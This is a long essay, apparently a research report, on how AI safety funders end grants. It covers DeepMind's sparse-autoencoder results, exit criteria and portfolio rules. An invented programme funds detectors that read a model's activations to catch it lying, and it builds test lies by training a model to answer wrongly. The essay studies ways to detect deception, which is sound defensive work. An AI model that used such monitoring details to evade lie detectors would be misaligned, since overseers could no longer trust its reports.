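The arrangement raised a conflict of interest, because Habryka helped to decide where the old fund's money went and also ran the platform that received most of it. Lightcone waived its 5% fee, which would have come to $140,000 at most. A commenter on the announcement welcomed this but pointed out that the larger risk was bias in choosing recipients, since many would be friends or former colleagues of the people deciding. The commenter thought such conflicts were inevitable in a small field, and acceptable if people acknowledged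 them. That seems fair, but it is a reason to publish who recommended each grant. By 1 November, Lightcone had published no list of grants from its first round.

It is too early to know whether the successor will fill the gap. An earlier defence of the old fund, *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, put the minimum useful scale at well over $1 million a year and warned that proposed replacements "often die quickly". At that scale, the new fund would use up its seed money in less than a year unless it found other donors.

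Small donors were affected too. Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which had collected money from more than 2,000 people and granted over $3.5 million since 2022. Longview says that running a public fund well takes sustained attention, and that it is better at advising major donors (Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*). Giving What We Can, which helps people choose charities, had relied on this fund and one other to spend the money in its own fund for reducing catastrophic risks. It approached eight possible replacements, but only one was ready to be evaluated, and that one covers nuclear weapons policy (Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026)). Most donations to its fund since October will therefore probably wait until it has evaluated more funds in early 2027.

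### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team that studies what happens inside AI models cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, a popular method. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. People cannot read this list directly because a single number usually responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers suspect that the model represents each concept as a direction, or particular combination of numbers, and that it represents more concepts than it has numbers.

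A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It rewrites the activations x as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

where b is a constant, each d is a direction it has learned, and each z measures how strongly that direction is present. Its training rewards an accurate reconstruction of x and penalises the use of many directions at once, so almost every z is zero. For one small Google model, x has 2,304 numbers and an autoencoder might learn 73,728 directions, with perhaps 160 active at a time. Arb Research, which reviews the field each year, summarises the theory of change as breaking a model's activations into basic parts and using these to identify deception and other misbehaviour.

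Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if the method would eventually do that, it should already be useful for something. They tried to detect when a user wanted help with something harmful, and compared autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple detector that calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in x. They expected a detector that used only a few meaningful directions to be harder to fool. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, some disguised with tricks absent from the training set.

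The opposite happened. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is guessing. A detector using one autoencoder direction could not fit even the training prompts. With about 20 directions it did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoders' reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts, which shows that the autoencoders were also discarding useful information.

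The autoencoders helped in one way, by showing that only the harmless prompts included questions, so a detector could have succeeded just by looking for question marks. The team corrected this before the comparison, and the correction also helped the linear probe.

Smith and his colleagues would not have changed course because of this test alone, but other groups had found similar weaknesses when they used autoencoders to detect concepts, remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. So the team stopped giving priority to basic research on the method and kept it as a tool. It said it might return if somebody made significant progress on the core problems, but did not define what would count as significant. The researchers lost little by the decision, because they moved to other questions within the same team.

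*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, was more critical of the team's own work. The team had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, mostly trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer directions, and now called this a significant tactical error. Nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be before it was useful. The paper recommended testing methods on practical tasks from the start. One commenter objected that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs, such as Newton's or Darwin's. That is a reasonable objection to judging every idea by its early uses, but it is weaker here because the team had invested in autoencoders for their expected uses.

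### What others have found since

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, reported that sparse autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets but gave no consistent advantage. The researchers had wanted sparse autoencoders to do better, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they describe being "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared each time they found a stronger method to compare against.

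Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the method finds the right directions at all. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them, and the best recovered 43%, although all four reconstructed the activations fairly well. The team then fixed parts of some autoencoders at or near random values and compared them with fully trained ones on a real model:

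| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well people can interpret the directions, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random versions still learned something, since only some of their parts were fixed. But if they score nearly the same as fully trained versions on the usual measures, DeepMind's researchers were right to distrust a year of improvements in those scores.

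Later designs have not changed these findings much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes new versions that beat older ones on a standard benchmark, but only marginally on the 113 datasets used in the 2025 study. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and found that conclusions depend heavily on the task and the methods used for comparison. In one test of making a model answer in a chosen language, a simpler method scored 84.5 and an autoencoder scored 42.3, though differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

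These results mostly support DeepMind's decision for tasks where researchers know which concept they are looking for. They are weaker evidence about the search for concepts nobody has thought of, because a linear probe needs labelled examples and an autoencoder does not. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that autoencoders may still be useful for this kind of search. Stopping all research on the method would therefore have been riskier than one team's withdrawal.

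### Open Philanthropy's exit from criminal justice reform

In November 2021, the largest AI safety funder, then called Open Philanthropy, ended one of its first programmes, which aimed to reform American criminal justice. The programme had made hundreds of grants worth more than $130 million over six years. Robinson and Berger (2021), in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, praised the staff for influencing the field's priorities, attracting other donors and contributing to some notable wins. But they thought the money could do more good elsewhere, for example by paying for mosquito nets in Africa.

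The programme's two leaders, Chloe Cockburn and Jesse Rothman, moved to a new organisation called Just Impact, which received about $50 million over three and a half years. This was roughly $14 million a year, about a third less than the previous average of $22 million. Open Philanthropy left open further support, depending on Just Impact's results and on what else it could fund, but did not say what results it would need to see. Robinson and Berger called the spin-off an experiment and could imagine Open Philanthropy starting programmes and regularly making the mature ones independent.

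Doing this with AI safety would be much harder. Cockburn had advised other criminal justice donors for several years, but Coefficient now expects to give more to AI safety than all the other funders in the table combined. Coefficient tried something similar on a small scale in September 2026, when it handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot, with a grant to support it.

Coefficient is expanding its AI safety work and has given no sign that it plans to stop. But the criminal justice programme ended despite work that its funder admired, so good results might not protect a safety programme if Coefficient found a better use for the money.

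### What funders publish about renewals and endings

Open Philanthropy originally planned to publish an in-depth review of each grant. It changed its mind, Davis (2018) explained in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, because it expected many grants to fail and a few large successes to justify the rest, so it learned little by following each one closely. Staff would instead phone grantees about every six months. To renew a grant, the investigator would score the predictions made at the start and decide whether more work was worthwhile, without repeating the whole investigation.

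Davis is right that a funder learns little from one failure if the grant had only a 50% chance of success, but it can learn much more from a group of grants. If 20 independent grants each had a 50% chance, the probability of five or fewer succeeding would be about 2%. Open Philanthropy was already scoring its predictions, so it could have published such totals without exposing any grantee. Davis also raises the harder problem that grants for advocacy or building a field rarely have a clear result to score.

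Davis gives one example of a grant that Open Philanthropy chose not to renew, for a project to help Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States. The project placed 58 people in 2016, against a goal of 150. After the grant ended, two of the farms obtained 59 more visas without the funder's help. Davis admits in a footnote that the decision may have been premature, or that the project may no longer have needed money. Funders seldom publish this much about a grant they may have been wrong to end.

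Neither Davis's article nor Coefficient's 2026 announcement gives a condition that would automatically end a grant. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient's public database omits its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

Other funders publish less or different information. Longview sends reports on its private funds only to their donors, which it says lets it support riskier or confidential projects (Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*). SFF lists the grants it recommends and their amounts. UK AISI has named its 60 grantees and described how it chose them, but its announcement does not explain how it will decide whether to stop a project. LTFF's most recent written report on its grants covered the year to March 2024. Its successor has promised quarterly reports, the first due before the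 end of 2026, and EA Funds has asked donors to judge the new fund by them.

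## Exit criteria and portfolio rules for AI safety funders

Few AI safety funders say publicly which results would make them end a grant. To write such a criterion, a funder has to estimate how likely the work is to succeed and what success would be worth, and find a test that could change its decision. The calculation below combines these judgements, using numbers invented for illustration.

Suppose a funder has paid for the first stage of a research agenda built on one idea, and gives the agenda a 20% chance of working. The stage ends with a test. An agenda that works passes 80% of the time. One that does not work still passes 30% of the time, through luck or because the test is too easy.

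### What a failed test should change

Out of 100 such agendas, 20 work, and 16 of those pass the test. Of the 80 that do not work, 24 pass. So 40 agendas pass, 16 of which work, and a pass raises the chance from 20% to 40%. Among the 60 that fail, only 4 work, so a fail lowers the chance to about 7%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answers:

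chance after a pass = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.40

chance after a fail = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.07

Suppose success is worth 10 and the next stage, which would finish the work, costs 1. Continuing is then worth 0.40 × 10 − 1 = 3 after a pass and 0.07 × 10 − 1, or about −0.3, after a fail. The funder should continue after a pass and stop after a fail, because the chance of success has to be at least 10% to justify the cost.

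This rule still stops 4 of the 20 agendas that would have worked, and 24 of the 40 agendas it continues will fail. Without the test, the funder would pay for every agenda and gain 1 on average. With it, the funder continues 40% of agendas and gains an average of 3 on each, or an average of 1.2 across all agendas. The funder should therefore pay no more than 0.2 for the test, a fifth of the cost of the next stage.

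The table changes one input at a time and shows where the decision flips.

| Input | In the example | Continue even after a fail if it is | Stop even after a pass if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of working before the test | 20% | above 28% | below 4% |
| Value of success | 10 | above 15 | below 2.5 |
| Cost of the next stage | 1 | below 0.67 | above 4 |
| Chance that a working agenda passes | 80% | below 69% | never, with a sensible test |
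| Chance that a useless agenda passes | 30% | above 55% | never |

The decision to stop after a failed test depends more on the funder's initial estimates than the decision to continue after a pass. A funder who put the initial chance of success at 30% instead of 20% would continue despite the failure, so two reasonable people could disagree about the same result. The value of success is the hardest input to estimate in AI safety, because nobody can say whether a good way to detect a deceptive model is worth 10 or 15 times the next grant. That is a reason to write down the estimates before the test, while nobody knows which decision they will support.

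Stopping completely can also be expensive. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the funder will later want the agenda back, perhaps because newer AI models make the method practical, and that rebuilding the team and its tools would cost 3. The expected cost of rebuilding is 0.15 × 3 = 0.45, so a core grant of 0.2 that avoids the need to rebuild is cheaper than a full stop. The full stop is cheaper if the chance of a restart is below about 7% or rebuilding would cost less than 1.33.

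A core grant needs its own end date because its cost grows with the length of the wait. If 0.2 pays for only one year, the core grant becomes the more expensive choice after two and a quarter years. On these numbers, it would not have paid to keep Edinburgh's robotics group on a core grant for the ten years until the Alvey programme revived it.

### Paying to find out

A doubtful research agenda may still deserve a first stage of funding. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) gives the example of a start-up that needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion. It would return $10 million on average, so paying the whole sum at once would lose money on average. But suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of showing that the start-up's probability of success is 10%, and otherwise shows that it is zero. After a good result, the company would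 be worth $100 million on average, or $89 million after subtracting the $11 million investment. A 10% chance of $89 million is worth $8.9 million, so the experiment is a good investment if it costs less than that.

Funding in stages matters most when experts cannot pick winners at the start, and venture capitalists apparently cannot. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe a study of one large, successful firm whose partners scored each start-up when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the eventual results was only 0.1. Venture capitalists at least learn how much money they made, but AI safety grantmakers may never see such a clear result, so they have even less reason to trust their first impressions.

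Public funders can reason in the same way. In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin used data from 1980 to study a proposed US programme to make liquid fuel from coal. They assumed that development would need $10 billion in subsidies and that the government could stop paying at any point. On their figures, the government should continue as long as it expected the fuel to cost no more than $11 a barrel above imported oil. Fuel at that price would not be worth producing, but development might reveal that the true cost was much lower, and if it did not, the government could stop.

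Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, derived the general rule behind this result. Let C be the expected cost of finishing the work, μ the expected benefit, and σ the standard deviation of the benefit, a measure of how uncertain it is. The funder should continue if

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is a normally distributed quantity with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and the right-hand side is the average of those values of Y that are at least μ. If the benefit is certain, it has to cover the remaining cost. If σ is as large as C, an expected benefit of about 30% of the cost is enough. If σ is more than about 1.25 times C, the funder should carry on even if it expects no benefit on average.

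In the model, further spending steadily reduces the uncertainty, and the funder stops if the results are bad. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to fund the next stage only if that stage will reduce it. Without this condition, a grantmaker could justify almost anything, since everyone is uncertain about AI safety. The model also assumes that the funder reviews the work continuously, which no grantmaker can do. Weitzman and colleagues suspected that three or four possible stopping points would be almost as good.

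The same reasoning suggests cutting an agenda's budget before ending its funding. In the example above, an agenda that has failed once has a one in three chance of passing a second, independent test. A pass would raise its chance of working to 16% and make continuing worth 0.6, so the second test is worth up to 0.2. A second fail would lower the chance of working to 2%. If the second test is cheap enough, the funder should keep the agenda on a small budget and test it again. ARPA-E's records also support this approach, because about a third of its red ratings improved within three months.

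Strict stopping rules may frighten researchers away from risky ideas, but leniency may also keep radical projects from being funded. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, model an investor who promises to be patient with early failure. The promise makes more founders willing to try something new, but the investor can no longer abandon bad projects cheaply and so avoids the most radical ones. If all investors compete for founders by promising patience, the most radical projects may get no funding.

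In this model, founders want patience because failure leaves them worse off. A funder could keep its right to stop and address that loss directly with a tie-off grant that pays people enough to move on. This is an inference, because the model does not include tie-off grants. But it fits AI safety, where donors want unusual ideas and much of the work depends on junior researchers with few savings.

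### An exit plan for an invented programme

Imagine that a foundation starts a $12 million programme in January 2027. Its goal is to detect when an AI model tells a user something false although it could have given the right answer, which the plan calls a lie for short. Three teams receive $1 million a year each for three years to build detectors that read the model's activations, as the probes in DeepMind's study did. The other $3 million pays for tests and endings:

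| Item | Budget |
|---|---|
| Three research teams for three years | $9.0 million |
| Tests and judges | $1.1 million |
| Tie-off grants | $1.5 million |
| Core grant after a stop | $0.4 million |

The foundation's board approves a two-page exit plan and publishes it before the first payment. Board approval matters because staff cannot guarantee support that the board has not agreed to. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* describes a foundation whose staff believed an initiative would last ten years, while the board had committed to five. Only two of its ten grantees could continue the work as planned.

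The evidence for the steps below varies in strength. "Good" support means a study with a comparison group backs the step. "Moderate" means several cases or one relevant study point towards the step, but nobody has tested it directly. "Weak" means the step rests on a single case or on practitioners' advice.

**Goal, method and team.** The plan states what would end each of them separately.

| Level | In this programme | What would end support |
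|---|---|---|
| Goal | Detecting lies | AI companies already share detectors that work, or nobody who runs AI systems wants one |
| Method | Reading activations | All three teams reach the stop threshold |
| Team | Each research group | That group alone reaches it |

If all three detectors fail, the foundation moves the money to other ways of detecting lies. Readers of the ALPAC report drew a much wider conclusion. Support for moving the money is moderate.

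**Dated tests.** A group that receives no research money from the programme runs three tests, in January 2028, July 2028 and January 2029. For each, it uses the strongest AI model whose developers have released its weights by then. It collects 1,000 honest answers and produces 1,000 lies by training the model to give wrong answers to questions it otherwise gets right. The teams see none of this material beforehand. Each detector's score is the share of lies it catches while flagging at most 1% of honest answers.

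The group runs the same test on a text monitor, a second AI model that reads only the conversation, to guard against the weak comparisons that misled researchers on sparse autoencoders. The independent tests are based on DARPA's speech programme after 1984, and the evidence for them is moderate.

If a team's detector catches fewer than 10 percentage points more lies than the text monitor, the funder halves the team's budget until the next test. If the lead is under 5 points in two consecutive tests, the funder ends the team's funding. For example, if the text monitor catches 60% of lies, a detector has to catch at least 70% for its team to keep a full budget. With 1,000 lies in the sample, chance would typically move the gap by about two points, so a five-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

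The foundation's president may override a threshold only if they publish their reasons, and the programme manager who chose the teams may not override one at all. Guenzel and Liu's study of drug trials is moderate evidence for taking the decision away from the person who began the work. The evidence for automatic thresholds is weak, because none of the eight programmes had one.

Passing a test must also lead to further funding, which it did not for ARPA's speech researchers. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf make the same point about start-ups, which can do well in an early experiment and still collapse because investors have run short of capital. The foundation therefore states in the plan how much it has set aside for a second phase, and does not spend that money on other programmes before the last test.

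**Judges.** Two judges come from inside the foundation and three from outside. The outsiders are a researcher who works on a rival method, an engineer who would have to use the detectors, and a statistician from another field. Before each test, all five judges write down the results they expect. They then recommend what to do, and the teams' reply appears next to their report. The plan requires the judges to publish their comments on particular projects because Lighthill kept his private. The evidence for publishing a reply is weak, since the replies to Lighthill did not save anyone's funding, but they let readers check his argument.

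**What to keep.** From the first year, the teams have to release code that runs on ordinary computers, because some of the software from Japan's Fifth Generation project no longer runs on any. If the method stops, a core grant of $200,000 a year for two years keeps one engineer, the test material and the best detector. The teams also publish what failed. Cao Yu and colleagues found that the Hazen Foundation used its theory of change to choose which of its grantees' abilities to sustain, and a research funder could use its own to choose which tools and datasets to keep. Support is moderate for preserving software and weak for the size of the core grant.

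**Restart.** The engineer repeats the test on a new model every six months, at little cost. The foundation reconsiders the method if the old detector gets 10 points ahead of the text monitor, or if the text monitor's score falls by a third because newer models lie in ways that are harder to spot. Numeric thresholds let outsiders point out when the foundation should look again. DeepMind's team did not set any for sparse autoencoders. The evidence for this rule is weak, because none of the cases had a written condition for restarting.

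If all three teams failed the first two tests, the method would end in July 2028. After paying for the tie-off grants, the core grant and the whole budget for tests and judges, the foundation would still have more than $5 million to spend on other methods.

### Notice and final grants

In this plan, a team that has to stop receives half its original budget for another twelve months. It has already spent six months on half its budget, so its staff have eighteen months between the first bad result and the last payment.

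The length of notice is a judgement, but there is good evidence that teams need some cover. Tham and colleagues found that even funding gaps of one to three months drove people out. An NIH application that succeeds at the first attempt typically takes 8 to 20 months to produce funds, so a year's notice may be too short for a university team that has to turn to public money. Some AI safety funders decide within days, but few of them could replace a large grant.

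Foundations give similar advice. *When Shift Happens, What Does It Mean for Philanthropy to Leave Well?* (Bell, Teleki and Vazquez, 2026) recommends reducing support over at least a year. The Skillman Foundation in Detroit, where Bell works, took three years over a recent exit and gave relatively more to the small organisations that depended on it most. Bell told Grantmakers In Health that the foundation cannot judge its own work, so it has hired outside evaluators to ask its grantees how the exit went.

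Little research shows which of these practices help most. Only one of the exits that Kibbe studied for *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* was evaluated afterwards, and the foundation did not share the evaluation.

Funders disagree about whether to restrict final grants. In Kibbe's interviews, the people most satisfied with an exit described generous, flexible final grants, while money for fundraising consultants mostly produced poor results. One funder had more success bringing in new donors itself. But Skillman added money specifically for planning and fundraising, because nonprofits often spend unrestricted money on the people they serve and neglect their own future. Research teams mainly need money for salaries, so flexible final grants, along with introductions to other donors, are probably the better default in AI safety.

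Published thresholds also help with a problem that Bell and her colleagues leave unsolved. If a foundation warns grantees early, it may alarm them unnecessarily, but if it waits, they have less time to prepare. A team that knows the threshold and its own score can see that its funding is at risk as soon as the foundation does. The foundation still has to explain what it is doing. One of Cao Yu's interviewees warned that funders often increase their activity in the last years of an initiative, which grantees may mistake for a sign that the money will continue.

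### Rules for a whole portfolio

A funder with many programmes needs portfolio rules as well as an exit plan for each programme, so that ending one does not cause a field to collapse.

| Rule | Main case or study behind it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for several methods on one problem | IBM kept hidden Markov models alive while ARPA preferred Harpy | Moderate |
| Check who else pays before leaving | MacArthur's exit from nuclear security | Moderate |
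| Stagger the end dates of grants | Tham and colleagues' comparison of laboratories | Moderate |
| Pay for shared tests | DARPA's speech research after 1984 | Moderate |
| Review a programme when AI progress overtakes an assumption | ARIA's cancelled award | Weak |

If a problem has three possible solutions, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 49%, provided they succeed or fail independently. Three teams using the same method have a chance close to 20%, because a flaw in the method would defeat all of them. The teams in the invented programme all use the same method, so the foundation should also fund at least one other approach, such as better text monitors. It shouldn't split the money too thinly, though, because a team may fail simply for lack of funding.

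**Other funders.** Before leaving a field, a funder can ask each grantee what share of its income would disappear and who might replace it. Totals for the whole field are not enough, as the dispute over MacArthur's exit showed. In Kibbe's cases, exits went worst where the funder had taken a central role, given far more than anyone else, or left sooner than people expected. All three risks apply to Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder in AI safety. A dominant funder should give longer notice than a small one, though no study shows how much longer.

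**End dates.** "If you have only one R01 grant, then you are really exposed," one laboratory head told Tham and colleagues, referring to the NIH's most common grant. They found that funding delays had no effect on staff in laboratories that held several. An AI safety funder can imitate this by giving an organisation two grants that end a year apart, so that a late decision on one does not leave it unable to pay staff. Grants from different funders are better, because they also protect the organisation if one funder leaves altogether.

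Shared tests help newcomers as well as funders. After Amazon began renting out computing power, software start-ups could try ideas far more cheaply. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf report that venture capitalists then backed younger and less proven founders in the industries that benefited. A public test for lie detectors could similarly help a graduate student with a good idea and no reputation win funding. But shared tests may lead everyone to copy the current leader, as critics said of DARPA's speech tests. Funders can reduce this risk by letting new methods take part for two years before their scores affect their budgets.

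**Review triggers.** Each programme should list the assumptions about AI it depends on, with a number for each. In the invented programme, one trigger would be a text monitor that catches more than 90% of lies, because no detector could then beat it by 10 points. The foundation would have to meet at once and decide whether to change the test or declare the problem solved. After its nuclear grants ended, the Hewlett Foundation also concluded that funders need better triggers. Its staff had kept pursuing specific targets after the opportunities had changed, according to The Foundation Review. ARIA reacted to AI progress without a written trigger.

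### Objections to criteria fixed in advance

Researchers can game criteria. Hewlett's grantees reported how many conferences they had organised and papers they had written, and the great majority said they had met or exceeded their targets. Nobody formally measured whether this work advanced the foundation's policy goals. Start-up founders have similar incentives, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf cite economists who suggest that founders misrepresent their progress to win the next round of funding.

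Hidden tests are harder to game, because a team cannot prepare for material it has not seen. But a team can still learn what kind of lie the testers tend to use, so the testers have to vary it each time. A funder should also pay for a score only if it would pay for what the score measures. For example, better reconstruction scores for sparse autoencoders did not show whether the method was useful.

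A related complaint is that criteria favour easily measured work, and evidence from venture capital supports this. According to Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, the cost of a first experiment with an internet product fell from about $5 million to under $50,000 in a decade, while biotechnology benefited much less. They argue that this draws investors towards fields with cheap experiments, whether or not those fields need the money most.

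AI safety has the same imbalance. A lie detector is fairly cheap to test, but nobody has a quick test for a theory of how to control an AI system that outperforms its overseers. A funder can set aside a fixed share of its budget, perhaps a quarter, for work without numerical thresholds, and support good people for a fixed term of about five years. It should avoid inventing a test for this work. In the calculation above, a test that more than 55% of useless agendas pass never changes the decision, so any money spent on it is wasted.

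Nobody can count the disasters that AI safety research has prevented, so critics who say the field has no agreed measures are right about its final goal. But an exit criterion requires agreement only between a funder, its judges and its grantees. They can agree on whether a method beats a simpler one, or whether any AI company has adopted it. Where even that is impossible, staff can write down predictions and score them later, as Open Philanthropy planned to do.

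Hewlett's evaluators recommended intermediate signs of progress, such as stronger organisations and new allies. These are reasonable for policy work, where the final result depends on governments. But they are easy to find in hindsight, so a funder that wants to detect failure has to choose them in advance.

Criteria for AI research may go out of date within months. ARIA's plan of early 2024 needed changing after less than two years. A fixed score would also go out of date, so the invented programme compares each detector with a rival method on the newest public model. A funder should make any other changes to the criteria before the judges have seen the results, and the judges should approve them. ARPA-E's shifting milestones show the risk of changing criteria more casually. Frequent revision would also wear down the teams, so a funder should revise its criteria on the test dates unless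 a trigger forces an earlier review.

The lack of independent experts is harder to solve, as the reviews by Lighthill and by ICOT's guests showed. AI safety is small enough that most qualified judges have worked with the applicants or compete with them for money. A blind test helps because testers score answers without knowing whose detector produced them. For other judgments, the funder can publish the judges' connections and give more weight to criticism from friends and praise from rivals. The judges should also include people who would use the results, like the Navy staff who tried DARPA's planning software.

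Small funds cannot afford panels and hidden tests. In the example, a test was worth a fifth of the next stage, so a fund considering a $50,000 renewal should spend at most $10,000 on checking the work. That would pay an outside researcher for several days, and reading the results and questioning the team may take only one. Small funds can also use results from tests that larger funders have paid for. Weitzman and colleagues found that even a single stopping point came reasonably close to continuous review, so one honest check halfway through may be enough.

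A fund that lacks time even for that can make a single grant with a fixed end date and say clearly that it will not renew the grant. Kibbe found that funders and grantees generally coped better with exits they had expected from the start.
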